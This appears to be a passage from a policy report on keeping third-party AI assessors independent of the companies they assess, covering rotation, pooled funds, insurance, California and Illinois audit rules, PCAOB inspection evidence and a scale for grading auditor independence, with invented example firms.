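Changing who pays may not be enough to make ratings accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping for ratings inflated them, but disputes that removing that incentive would make them accurate. An assessor with no reason to favour Larkfield may also have no reason to work hard. Gujarat's reform dealt with both problems by stopping plants from choosing their auditors and checking the auditors' work.

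### Remedies that leave the choice with the client

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to introduce. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading AI companies to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms of engagement that make it harder to seek out a favourable auditor. A scheme can require both immediately. But it was public knowledge before 2008 that banks paid for their own ratings, and investors still relied on them. Larkfield would reveal more by listing every assessor it had approached, hired or dropped in the past three years. A shop that saw three names on the list would at least have a reason to ask why.

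Payment in advance stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad result. New York's attorney general secured an agreement of this kind with the credit rating agencies in 2008. Advance payment doesn't remove the assessor's incentive to please the client in order to be hired again the next year.

A revenue cap limits how much of an assessor's income may come from one client. It would hardly affect Northgate, which has 100 clients of similar size, but it could be unworkable for the most capable AI systems. An assessor that worked only for six large developers would get at least a sixth of its income, about 17 per cent, from one of them, so a 15 per cent cap would ban it. The work might then go to large consultancies, which get little of their income from AI but have other services to sell to the same companies. It would be better to let a specialist exceed the cap if someone back-checks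 its work for that client.

Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that come from people's jobs rather than from the firm's income. Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in both directions between assessors and the companies they assess. Someone who has just left Larkfield would be judging former colleagues' work and perhaps their own, and an assessor who hopes to join Larkfield has a reason not to annoy it. Cooling-off periods also shrink the pool of assessors, in a field that Brundage and colleagues estimate has probably only a few hundred full-time specialists. A ban on working for one particular company is much less restrictive than a ban on moving between assessment and industry.

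Rotation requires the client to change assessor after a set period. The table shows how much rotation changes the assessor's reward for leniency, assuming that every client that passes would return if it could, but only half of those that fail would. The reward includes only next year's fee from one client.

| How the assessor gets the client | Expected fee after a pass | Expected fee after a refusal | Reward for a pass |
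|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses freely | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Client chooses, but must switch after four years (average) | $15,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Random draw among five assessors each year | $4,000 | $4,000 | None |

Rotation removes the assessor's reward for leniency only in the final year with a client. Even then, the assessor may want a reputation for leniency among other clients, who will also need a new assessor eventually. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting. In 2002, American legislators decided not to require rotation for financial auditors, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified for it.

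Changing assessors often also wastes what they have learned about a client. This matters for AI because testing has to be continuous. Fathom explains in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments lasting more than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know the client. A scheme could draw Larkfield's assessor at random and keep it for three years, during which Larkfield could dismiss it only with the scheme owner's consent.

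### A pooled fund with its own administrator

Under random assignment, someone has to draw the assessor and pay them. In the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, the law would require AI companies to pay sliding-scale fees into a fund in advance. A fund administrator would collect the money, choose the assessors and pay them. The administrator would be part of the body that decides who qualifies as an IVO, but would have separate governance that excludes both companies and IVOs. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees.

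The administrator would have IVOs bid for work by submitting an evaluation plan, rather than assign it purely by lot. A committee with fixed terms would first judge each plan's technical quality, security and staffing, then compare prices only among the plans that were good enough. If several IVOs qualified, they could take turns or compete further. Larkfield could object to an assessor with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but expecting a bad result would not be grounds for requesting a different one.

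The fund would pay the assessor for reaching milestones, such as delivering the evidence in a form others can inspect. It would also keep a protected reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto these back-checks. The reserve is therefore the part most worth keeping if fees are cut. If 100 companies each needed a $20,000 assessment, and the fund repeated one in five, the back-checks would add $4,000 per company. With another $2,000 for administration, the fee would be $26,000.

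In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party directly hired the auditor. The models Kalkar and colleagues draw on don't show an alternative working at scale. American public companies pay a compulsory fee for the board that oversees financial auditors, but the fee funds the board rather than the auditors. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. The closest match is the power of Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, to appoint an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. The FCA can also let the firm make the appointment, so a scheme that copied this power should leave that option out.

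Paying assessors from a fund gives them a reason to please whoever runs it. Under this plan, one institution would license an IVO, give it work and pay it, so an IVO that fell out with the institution could lose its whole business. Separate governance helps, but a random draw among the qualified bidders would help more, because it would leave the administrator less room to favor certain IVOs.

A developer can withhold access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need developers' cooperation to get access to future models, so they may soften a finding even if a charity pays their salaries. The fund's rules should therefore specify, before the draw, which records and model versions the developer must hand over and by when.

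A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposed that leading AI companies pool money in a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founders together and provide the first capital. But a company could stop paying after a harsh report.

A private scheme owner can do much of this without a law. It could collect the assessment fee with each application, draw the assessor from its approved list and refuse its mark to anyone who hired their own assessor. Larkfield might then choose a different scheme, so this works best where buyers insist on a particular mark.

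### Insurance that puts capital at risk

Another approach is to have the assessor chosen and paid by someone who loses money if the assessment is wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, on the grounds that an insurer would put its own capital behind its judgement of the risk. Brundage and colleagues likewise call insurers "natural principals" for auditing, meaning they are well suited to hire the auditor.

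Under this arrangement, Larkfield could still shop around for an insurer, and would presumably choose the cheapest. But an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money when claims arrive, while a lenient assessor has already collected its fee. An organisation that only earns commission on policies, as AIUC appears to, does not have the same incentive to judge the risk accurately. The insurance has to be compulsory because the companies with the most to hide from an insurer would otherwise go without it.

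The approach is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion in capital and covers a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the insurer can't lose more than its $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year, and it has little reason to spend more than that on finding and reducing the danger. A limit on the policy would have the same effect. Insurance therefore suits refund agents, whose harms are frequent and fairly small, much better than catastrophic risk. A government could require insurers to hold more capital, or it could cover the largest losses itself, in which case it would need its own assessor.

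### The argument over competing assessors

Fathom's case for IVOs relies on competition. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license several IVOs, and developers who chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. An IVO that failed to secure those outcomes could lose its licence. Supporters argue that officials understand these systems less well than the companies building them, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up with the technology. They say IVOs would be closer to it, and that competition would push them to invent better tests.

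In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl replies that assessors would compete on speed and price instead. The rating agencies also had government recognition but no good reason to be strict. Their penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival, whereas an agency that refused to go along with the banks would have lost business at once. Scholl adds that the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. Buyers can't be counted on to demand strictness either. Someone who buys a building doesn't want it to burn down, but a company that buys an AI system may not bear the harm the system does to others, and might even prefer a product whose maker spent less on compliance.

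Scholl argues that random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient IVO, but it would also stop IVOs from competing for business with better tests, which was the reason for having a market.

Assessors can compete for the approval of somebody other than the client, provided work isn't assigned purely by lot. The auditors in Gujarat had no say in which plants they got, but they could still earn more by being more accurate. An AI fund could plant faults in a few agents, see which assessors found them, and adjust the odds of the draw in their favour. If five assessors normally got 20 per cent of the work each, the most successful could get 30 per cent the following year. An assessor would then profit from working out how to catch refunds paid in two halves.

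It is unclear whether this would produce much innovation. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants with standard equipment, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether auditors would invent new tests. But it is strong evidence against a market in which developers pick their own IVO, and Fathom's supporters would have a much stronger proposal if they dropped that part.

### What current rules require

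California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed alongside SB 813, regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law must register first. According to Mondaq, auditors may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, and the state can remove violators from the register.

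These rules cover consultants who audit their own advice and employees who move between client and auditor, though the 12-month rule applies only to people who come from the client, not to auditors who leave to join it. The summary includes no limit on the client's freedom to choose, pay and replace its auditor. An ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't count as a disqualifying interest, since that would rule out almost every auditor. It is less clear whether a fee would count if it made up 60 per cent of the auditor's income. The state could usefully publish the share of income above which it will presume that an auditor's objectivity has suffered.

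Reports under AB 1405 must also include remediation measures for any deficiencies. An auditor that proposes these measures will judge its own advice at the next audit, as with fixes recommended under the FRONTIER Act. This is in tension with the ban on evaluating earlier work.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by making audits compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues summarise it as requiring large frontier developers to have independent, qualified professionals audit their catastrophic risk assessments every year. A developer therefore can't respond to a strict auditor by going without an audit, but the requirement alone doesn't stop it from looking for a more lenient auditor. Anyone relying on an Illinois audit should ask who chose the auditor, how long it has had the job, and what happened to the previous auditor.

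Evaluators have also begun to write standards for themselves. Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on standards, and AEF-1 is the forum's standard for third-party evaluations. A voluntary standard lets evaluators refuse bad terms together when any one of them could lose access by refusing alone. But it cannot oblige developers to hire evaluators that follow it. Because the forum's members are writing rules for their own conduct, someone outside the trade should check that they follow them.

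Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule, which they credit to Stosz and colleagues (2025), that individuals should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its shares. The rule is sensible and easy to check, but an evaluator who owns no shares may still work for an organisation that gets half its income from the company.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these commitments on independence, although it covers the most prominent companies. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on whether its controls operate as intended, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Desai objects that the accord doesn't define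 who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

The companies will also meet to establish standards and best practices, so they will help write the criteria as well as designing the controls under assessment and choosing and paying the assessor. An outside firm will do the assessment, but the companies will control nearly everything that could make it lenient.

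The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise. Letting that committee choose the assessors would reduce the companies' influence, but a politically appointed committee might choose assessors for their views, which is no better than choosing them for their leniency. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to this work because of their ideological leanings, particularly their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

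Companies could build on one part of the accord without waiting for a law. It requires each company to have an independent board committee that receives the outside assessor's reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. That committee could also hire the assessor, agree in advance on a fee for three years, and publicly disclose any request by management to replace the assessor. Its members would still owe their loyalty to the company, so this would be a much weaker safeguard than a pooled fund. But managers whose controls had just failed a test would no longer decide whether to rehire the assessor.

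## Checking whether a scheme's separation is real

A scheme's managers can run it as one business even if it has two companies, an outside committee and a pooled fund. How much an outsider can find out depends on who is asking. A regulator can usually demand the records, an insurer can refuse cover without them, and a large buyer can ask for them before signing a contract, but a small shop has to rely on what the scheme publishes.

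If a scheme won't answer a question, the safest assumption is that the answer would count against its independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander limit the grade of any AI auditor whose owner won't disclose which model it runs on, because "unknown is not independent". The same rule suits questions about a scheme's ownership and income.

### The procedure

The checks that need only documents come first, because they are cheap and may settle the matter.

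1. Trace ownership and control. Follow each organisation up to whoever can appoint its board, dismiss its chief executive or approve its budget. Company registers list shareholders, but a lender or the owner of the scheme's name can have as much control. It is a bad sign if one person or parent company can replace the managers on both sides.
2. Trace income. Ask for three years of income by source, and work out how much of it rises with the number of certificates. Include royalties, loans, cheap office space, insurance commissions and gifts from certified companies. A standards-setter that couldn't pay its staff if a quarter of the certificates lapsed is in a weak position to tighten anything.
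3. List the people who serve on both sides. Cover boards, drafting groups, committees and contractors, and find out what their bonuses depend on. An assessor who comments on a draft is useful. Someone who votes on the criteria and also manages the assessors is a bad sign.
4. Find out who issues binding interpretations. Pick a real ambiguity, such as whether a refund paid in two halves breaks the limit, and ask who settled it and where they published the answer. The worst reply is that the assessors "just know".
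5. Read the committee's powers and its minutes. The rules on votes and quorums matter less if nobody has ever used them, so look for a decision that management didn't want. Be suspicious if the minutes contain only presentations, or if members heard about a looser criterion after it took effect.
6. See who hears appeals. Ask how many there were, who decided them and how many succeeded. A bad sign is an appeal body that takes its legal advice from the department that defended the original decision.
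7. Examine refusals and withdrawals. Ask for abandoned applications too, because weak clients often drop out before anyone refuses them. It is a bad sign if no large client has ever failed, or if nobody has lost a certificate although many of the products have changed.
8. Commission back-checks. Draw the sample yourself, and hire someone with no tie to the scheme to repeat the work on the version that the assessor saw. A scheme that insists on choosing the files has probably answered your question.

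A single diagram of the owners, payments and shared staff helps with this check. Ghanem and Al-Bander's audit procedure includes one that records who pays, hosts and can instruct each party. Outsiders can compare it with contracts, payment records and declarations of interests. Anyone the diagram connects to both the standards-setter and the assessor deserves a closer look.

### How many certificates to back-check

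Suppose 5 per cent of a scheme's certificates are wrong. Back-checking 20 certificates at random gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong certificate (1 − 0.95²⁰). Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 59 back-checks.

| Share of certificates that are wrong | Chance that 20 back-checks find at least one | Back-checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
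| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

These figures assume a large scheme and a back-checker who never misses a fault. A small scheme needs fewer back-checks. If Northgate had issued 60 certificates and three were wrong, 38 back-checks would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three. In a large scheme with a 5 per cent error rate, a back-checker who recognises only four in five wrong certificates would have to check more, 74 in all, for the same chance.

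Twenty clean back-checks are not very reassuring. Even if 14 per cent of certificates were wrong, a sample of 20 would include no wrong ones about one time in 20.

Fifty-nine full back-checks at $20,000 each would cost $1.18 million, which few buyers could afford alone. Several insurers could split the cost, or a regulator could spread the work over three years if the criteria stayed much the same. Regrading the existing evidence costs only $5,000 a file, but it won't reveal a test that nobody ran.

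Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body check a mix of random cases, high-consequence cases and cases that prompted credible complaints. That is a sensible way to find bad work, but only the random cases can show how common bad work is, so the body should report the results from those cases separately. It should also recheck some refusals to certify, since a scheme can favour its existing clients by wrongly failing newcomers.

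### Comparing pass rates

Suppose one assessor passes 96 of 100 clients and another passes 80 of 100 against the same criteria. Together they pass 88 per cent. If that were the true rate for both, the standard error of the gap between them (roughly, the typical size of a chance difference) would be

√(0.88 × 0.12 × 2 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points.

The actual gap of 16 points is about three and a half times as large. Chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in 1,000 comparisons. A regulator who picks the widest gap among ten assessors has made 45 comparisons, so the evidence is a little weaker, but chance would still be an unlikely explanation.

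The assessor with the higher pass rate may be no more lenient, because clients choose their assessors. Suppose two assessors each have 100 clients, and both pass 98 per cent of those that have had a practice assessment and 70 per cent of those that haven't. If 93 of the first assessor's clients have had a practice assessment and only 36 of the second's have, the assessors will pass about 96 and 80 clients respectively, despite being equally strict. A strict assessor might even attract the best-prepared companies, because they want a certificate that impresses buyers.

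Back-checks on both assessors' passes can help distinguish between the two explanations. If better preparation explains the gap, wrong certificates should be no more common among the first assessor's clients than among the second's. The regulator could also give both assessors the same 20 files, or look for clients that one refused and the other then passed with no change to the product. Even a few such cases would suggest that clients are shopping for a pass.

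### Two companies with one parent

Calder Standards, an invented company, writes criteria for refund agents and owns the Calder mark. Its sister company, Calder Certification, assesses applicants. Calder Group owns both and advertises them as structurally separate. An outside firm, Brookmere, is also licensed to assess. A regulator deciding whether to recognise the mark works through the procedure.

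| Check | What the regulator finds | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Calder Group appoints both boards and both chief executives | Bad |
| Income | Calder Standards costs $1.2 million a year. Royalties of $3,000 on 176 certificates cover $528,000, and the group pays the other $672,000 | Bad |
| People | The group's finance director sits on both boards, and the drafters' bonuses depend on group profit | Bad |
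| Interpretations | Calder Standards has published four. Calder Certification's staff use 60 more that Brookmere has never seen | Bad |
| Committee | The outside members opened files of their own choice and blocked a looser refund criterion | Good |
| Appeals | An outside arbitrator hears the final stage and has overturned one refusal in three | Good |
| Refusals and withdrawals | Calder Certification passed 96 of 100 clients and Brookmere 80 of 100. Neither has withdrawn a certificate in two years | Unclear |
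| Back-checks | Two of 20 random certificates from Calder Certification were wrong | Bad, but imprecise |

The income check is the most revealing. Calder Standards has its own accounts, yet it gets 56 per cent of its budget from a parent that earns money from assessments. If it tightened the criteria and Calder Certification lost clients, the parent could cut Calder Standards' grant.

The regulator shouldn't treat the good signs as offsetting the bad ones. The committee did well to block the looser criterion, but it can't oversee 60 private interpretations it doesn't know about. The back-checks suggest an error rate of 10 per cent, though with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent.

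Calder could fix several of these problems without selling either company. It could publish the 60 interpretations, take the finance director off one board, end the profit-related bonuses and commit the grant for five years whatever the group earns. The regulator could then recognise the mark provisionally while it paid for another 39 back-checks. But Calder should stop calling the companies structurally separate until someone else owns one of them.

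### Who checks the assessors

Accreditation would help only partly with Calder. An accreditation body would examine Calder Certification's competence and impartiality and watch some of its assessments. But the accreditation standards contain only recommendations for scheme owners, so Calder Standards might not face the same scrutiny.

Kalkar and colleagues want a body with more power over individual assessments. After each quality check, it would accept the assessor's work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An assessor whose conclusions were unsupported would have to repeat the analysis or testing at its own expense. An assessor with serious or repeated failings would get no new work while the body reconsidered its status.

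Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, a counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Its inspectors might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep it from serving either one. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove members, so that no single government controlled it.

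Creating such a body would probably require a law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers meanwhile pay for public reports, published at least quarterly, on the supply and quality of audits. One measure in these reports would be how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

### The PCAOB's double role

According to the SEC (2026), the American securities regulator, the PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects auditors against them and disciplines those that fall short. So the PCAOB, the favourite model for overseeing AI auditors, breaks the rule that those who set standards should not apply them.

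Combining standards-setting with inspection is less dangerous at the PCAOB than at Northgate because the PCAOB earns nothing extra from a lenient inspection. Public companies and brokers pay its main fee, which the SEC (2026) set at $306 million for 2026. Audit firms also can't switch to a more lenient inspector, and the SEC must approve the PCAOB's standards and budget.

That oversight creates its own dependence. The SEC cut the 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent and appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who spent 40 years at the audit firm EY. He knows the work, and because he retired in 2019 he would satisfy most cooling-off rules. But a similar body for AI could change course just as quickly if its budget and leadership depended on one government.

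Logothetis also plans a formal process for PCAOB staff to give guidance on difficult auditing questions, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). If the staff publish their answers, every auditor will work from the same interpretation, but answering firms privately would recreate one of the main problems of a combined body.

### What its inspections changed

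The best evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits comes from comparing foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. American law requires it to inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let it in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that the two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The benefit appeared even in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

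Inspections also seem to improve work that the inspectors weren't there to check. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients that were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. Audits of these clients improved after the auditor's first PCAOB inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. An AI assessor might similarly improve all its work after an inspection of a few files.

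*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used the staggered start of the inspection regime to study its effect, and found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once the regime applied. This shows that investors found the figures more credible, but it doesn't show that the figures were more accurate.

These studies are good evidence for inspecting assessors. They can't show whether a separate standards-setter would have done better or worse, because the PCAOB both set the standards and inspected the auditors throughout.

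Its latest results illustrate why the double role still matters. Inspectors record a serious deficiency when they think an auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that inspectors found such deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they inspected at the four biggest firms in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years.

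The firms may really have improved. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), also found fewer problems, with significant findings in 34 per cent of files in 2023, 24 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2025. But the Canadian rate barely moved in the year when the American one more than halved. (The two regulators define and select cases differently, so this is only a rough comparison.)

The inspectors could also have become more lenient. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026) counts 39 enforcement actions against auditors by the PCAOB and SEC that year, down from 58. The PCAOB brought 84 per cent of its actions before its previous chair resigned in July. These figures show a change in enforcement but not necessarily in inspections, and inspectors were still finding many deficiencies at smaller firms. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant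 Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) gives 2025 deficiency rates of 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton.

Comparing firms by these rates has the same problem as comparing assessors by their pass rates. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that the inspected audits may not be representative and that results may not be comparable between firms or years. The samples are also small. The PCAOB (2026) found listed deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed. Even if it had chosen those audits at random, the rate for all of Deloitte's audits could plausibly be from about 1 to 13 per cent. The PCAOB adds that most deficiencies don't necessarily mean that a company's accounts were wrong.

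The PCAOB defines deficiencies, looks for them and reports the total, so its own figures can't show whether the audits or the inspections changed. An outside team could resolve much of that question by reinspecting a random sample of audits from 2023 and 2025 without knowing the original results. An AI equivalent of the PCAOB should have funding for such reinspections from the start, controlled by a separate organization.

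A certification scheme should also avoid the PCAOB's secrecy over discipline. The law keeps PCAOB disciplinary cases confidential until a settlement or final decision. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that, according to the SEC's chief accountant, audit firms therefore try to "slow roll" them. It also describes signs that the SEC may take over much of this work. Publishing charges against AI assessors on a fixed date would remove the incentive to delay.

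### Grading independence

Most rules treat an assessor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales and publishing all three grades with every audit of an AI agent.

| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same reporting line | A separate organisation that the client hires and pays | Someone other than the client appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
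| What technology they share | The same model, tools and hosting | A different model version, with some shared tools or hosting | A different model family, supplier and tools | No shared AI component, and separate access to the data |
| Who could alter the evidence | The agent itself | The operator or the AI provider | Nobody can change a record unnoticed after it is locked | The provider can't fabricate a record beforehand either |

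The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator-appointed auditor would score 3 for control, but 0 overall if it used the client's own model to read the agent's account of itself. Averaging would hide this weakness, even though one bad weakness can be enough to let a fault through.

Suppose Calder Certification checks Larkfield's agent with software built on the same model and tools as the agent, using logs that Larkfield could edit. This arrangement would score 2 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so 0 overall. Calder could check the refund limit without the shared model by using a short program that compares each payment with the limit. Larkfield could also give an outsider a digital fingerprint of each log, so that later changes would be detectable.

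Even untampered evidence can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a check of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 readings stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit. A perfectly signed and protected record of such a reading would still cover only part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the reading finished, what it covered and what it left out.

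The researchers' calculations suggest that, for an assessor, using different technology from the client can matter more than having a different employer. An outside firm using the client's model family finds and reports 8.9 per cent of the faults that the client missed, in the worst of four fault types. An internal team with different technology and well-protected evidence manages 51.6 per cent. But these figures come from a model whose inputs the researchers chose, not from measurements of real audits. They may be useful for deciding what to test, but a regulator shouldn't use them to set a pass mark.

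The overall grade can also mislead. That internal team gets a 1, yet in the model it finds a larger share of the faults than an audit with 2 on every scale, which finds 45.8 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that their suggested minimum grades are placeholders until someone plants faults in real systems and counts how many each kind of auditor finds.

They give assessment by an EU notified body a 3 for control, which looks too generous. The provider can choose the body and pays its fee, which fits their own description of a 2.

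None of the scales covers who wrote the criteria. An auditor could score 3 on all of them while applying a passing threshold it had set for its own benefit. A certification scheme could add a fourth scale, with 0 if the assessor writes the criteria, 1 if another department or a sister company writes them, 2 if a separate body writes them but earns more when more clients pass, and 3 if a separate body writes them and has no such incentive. Calder would get a 1, and would have to print that beside its mark instead of the words "structurally separate".
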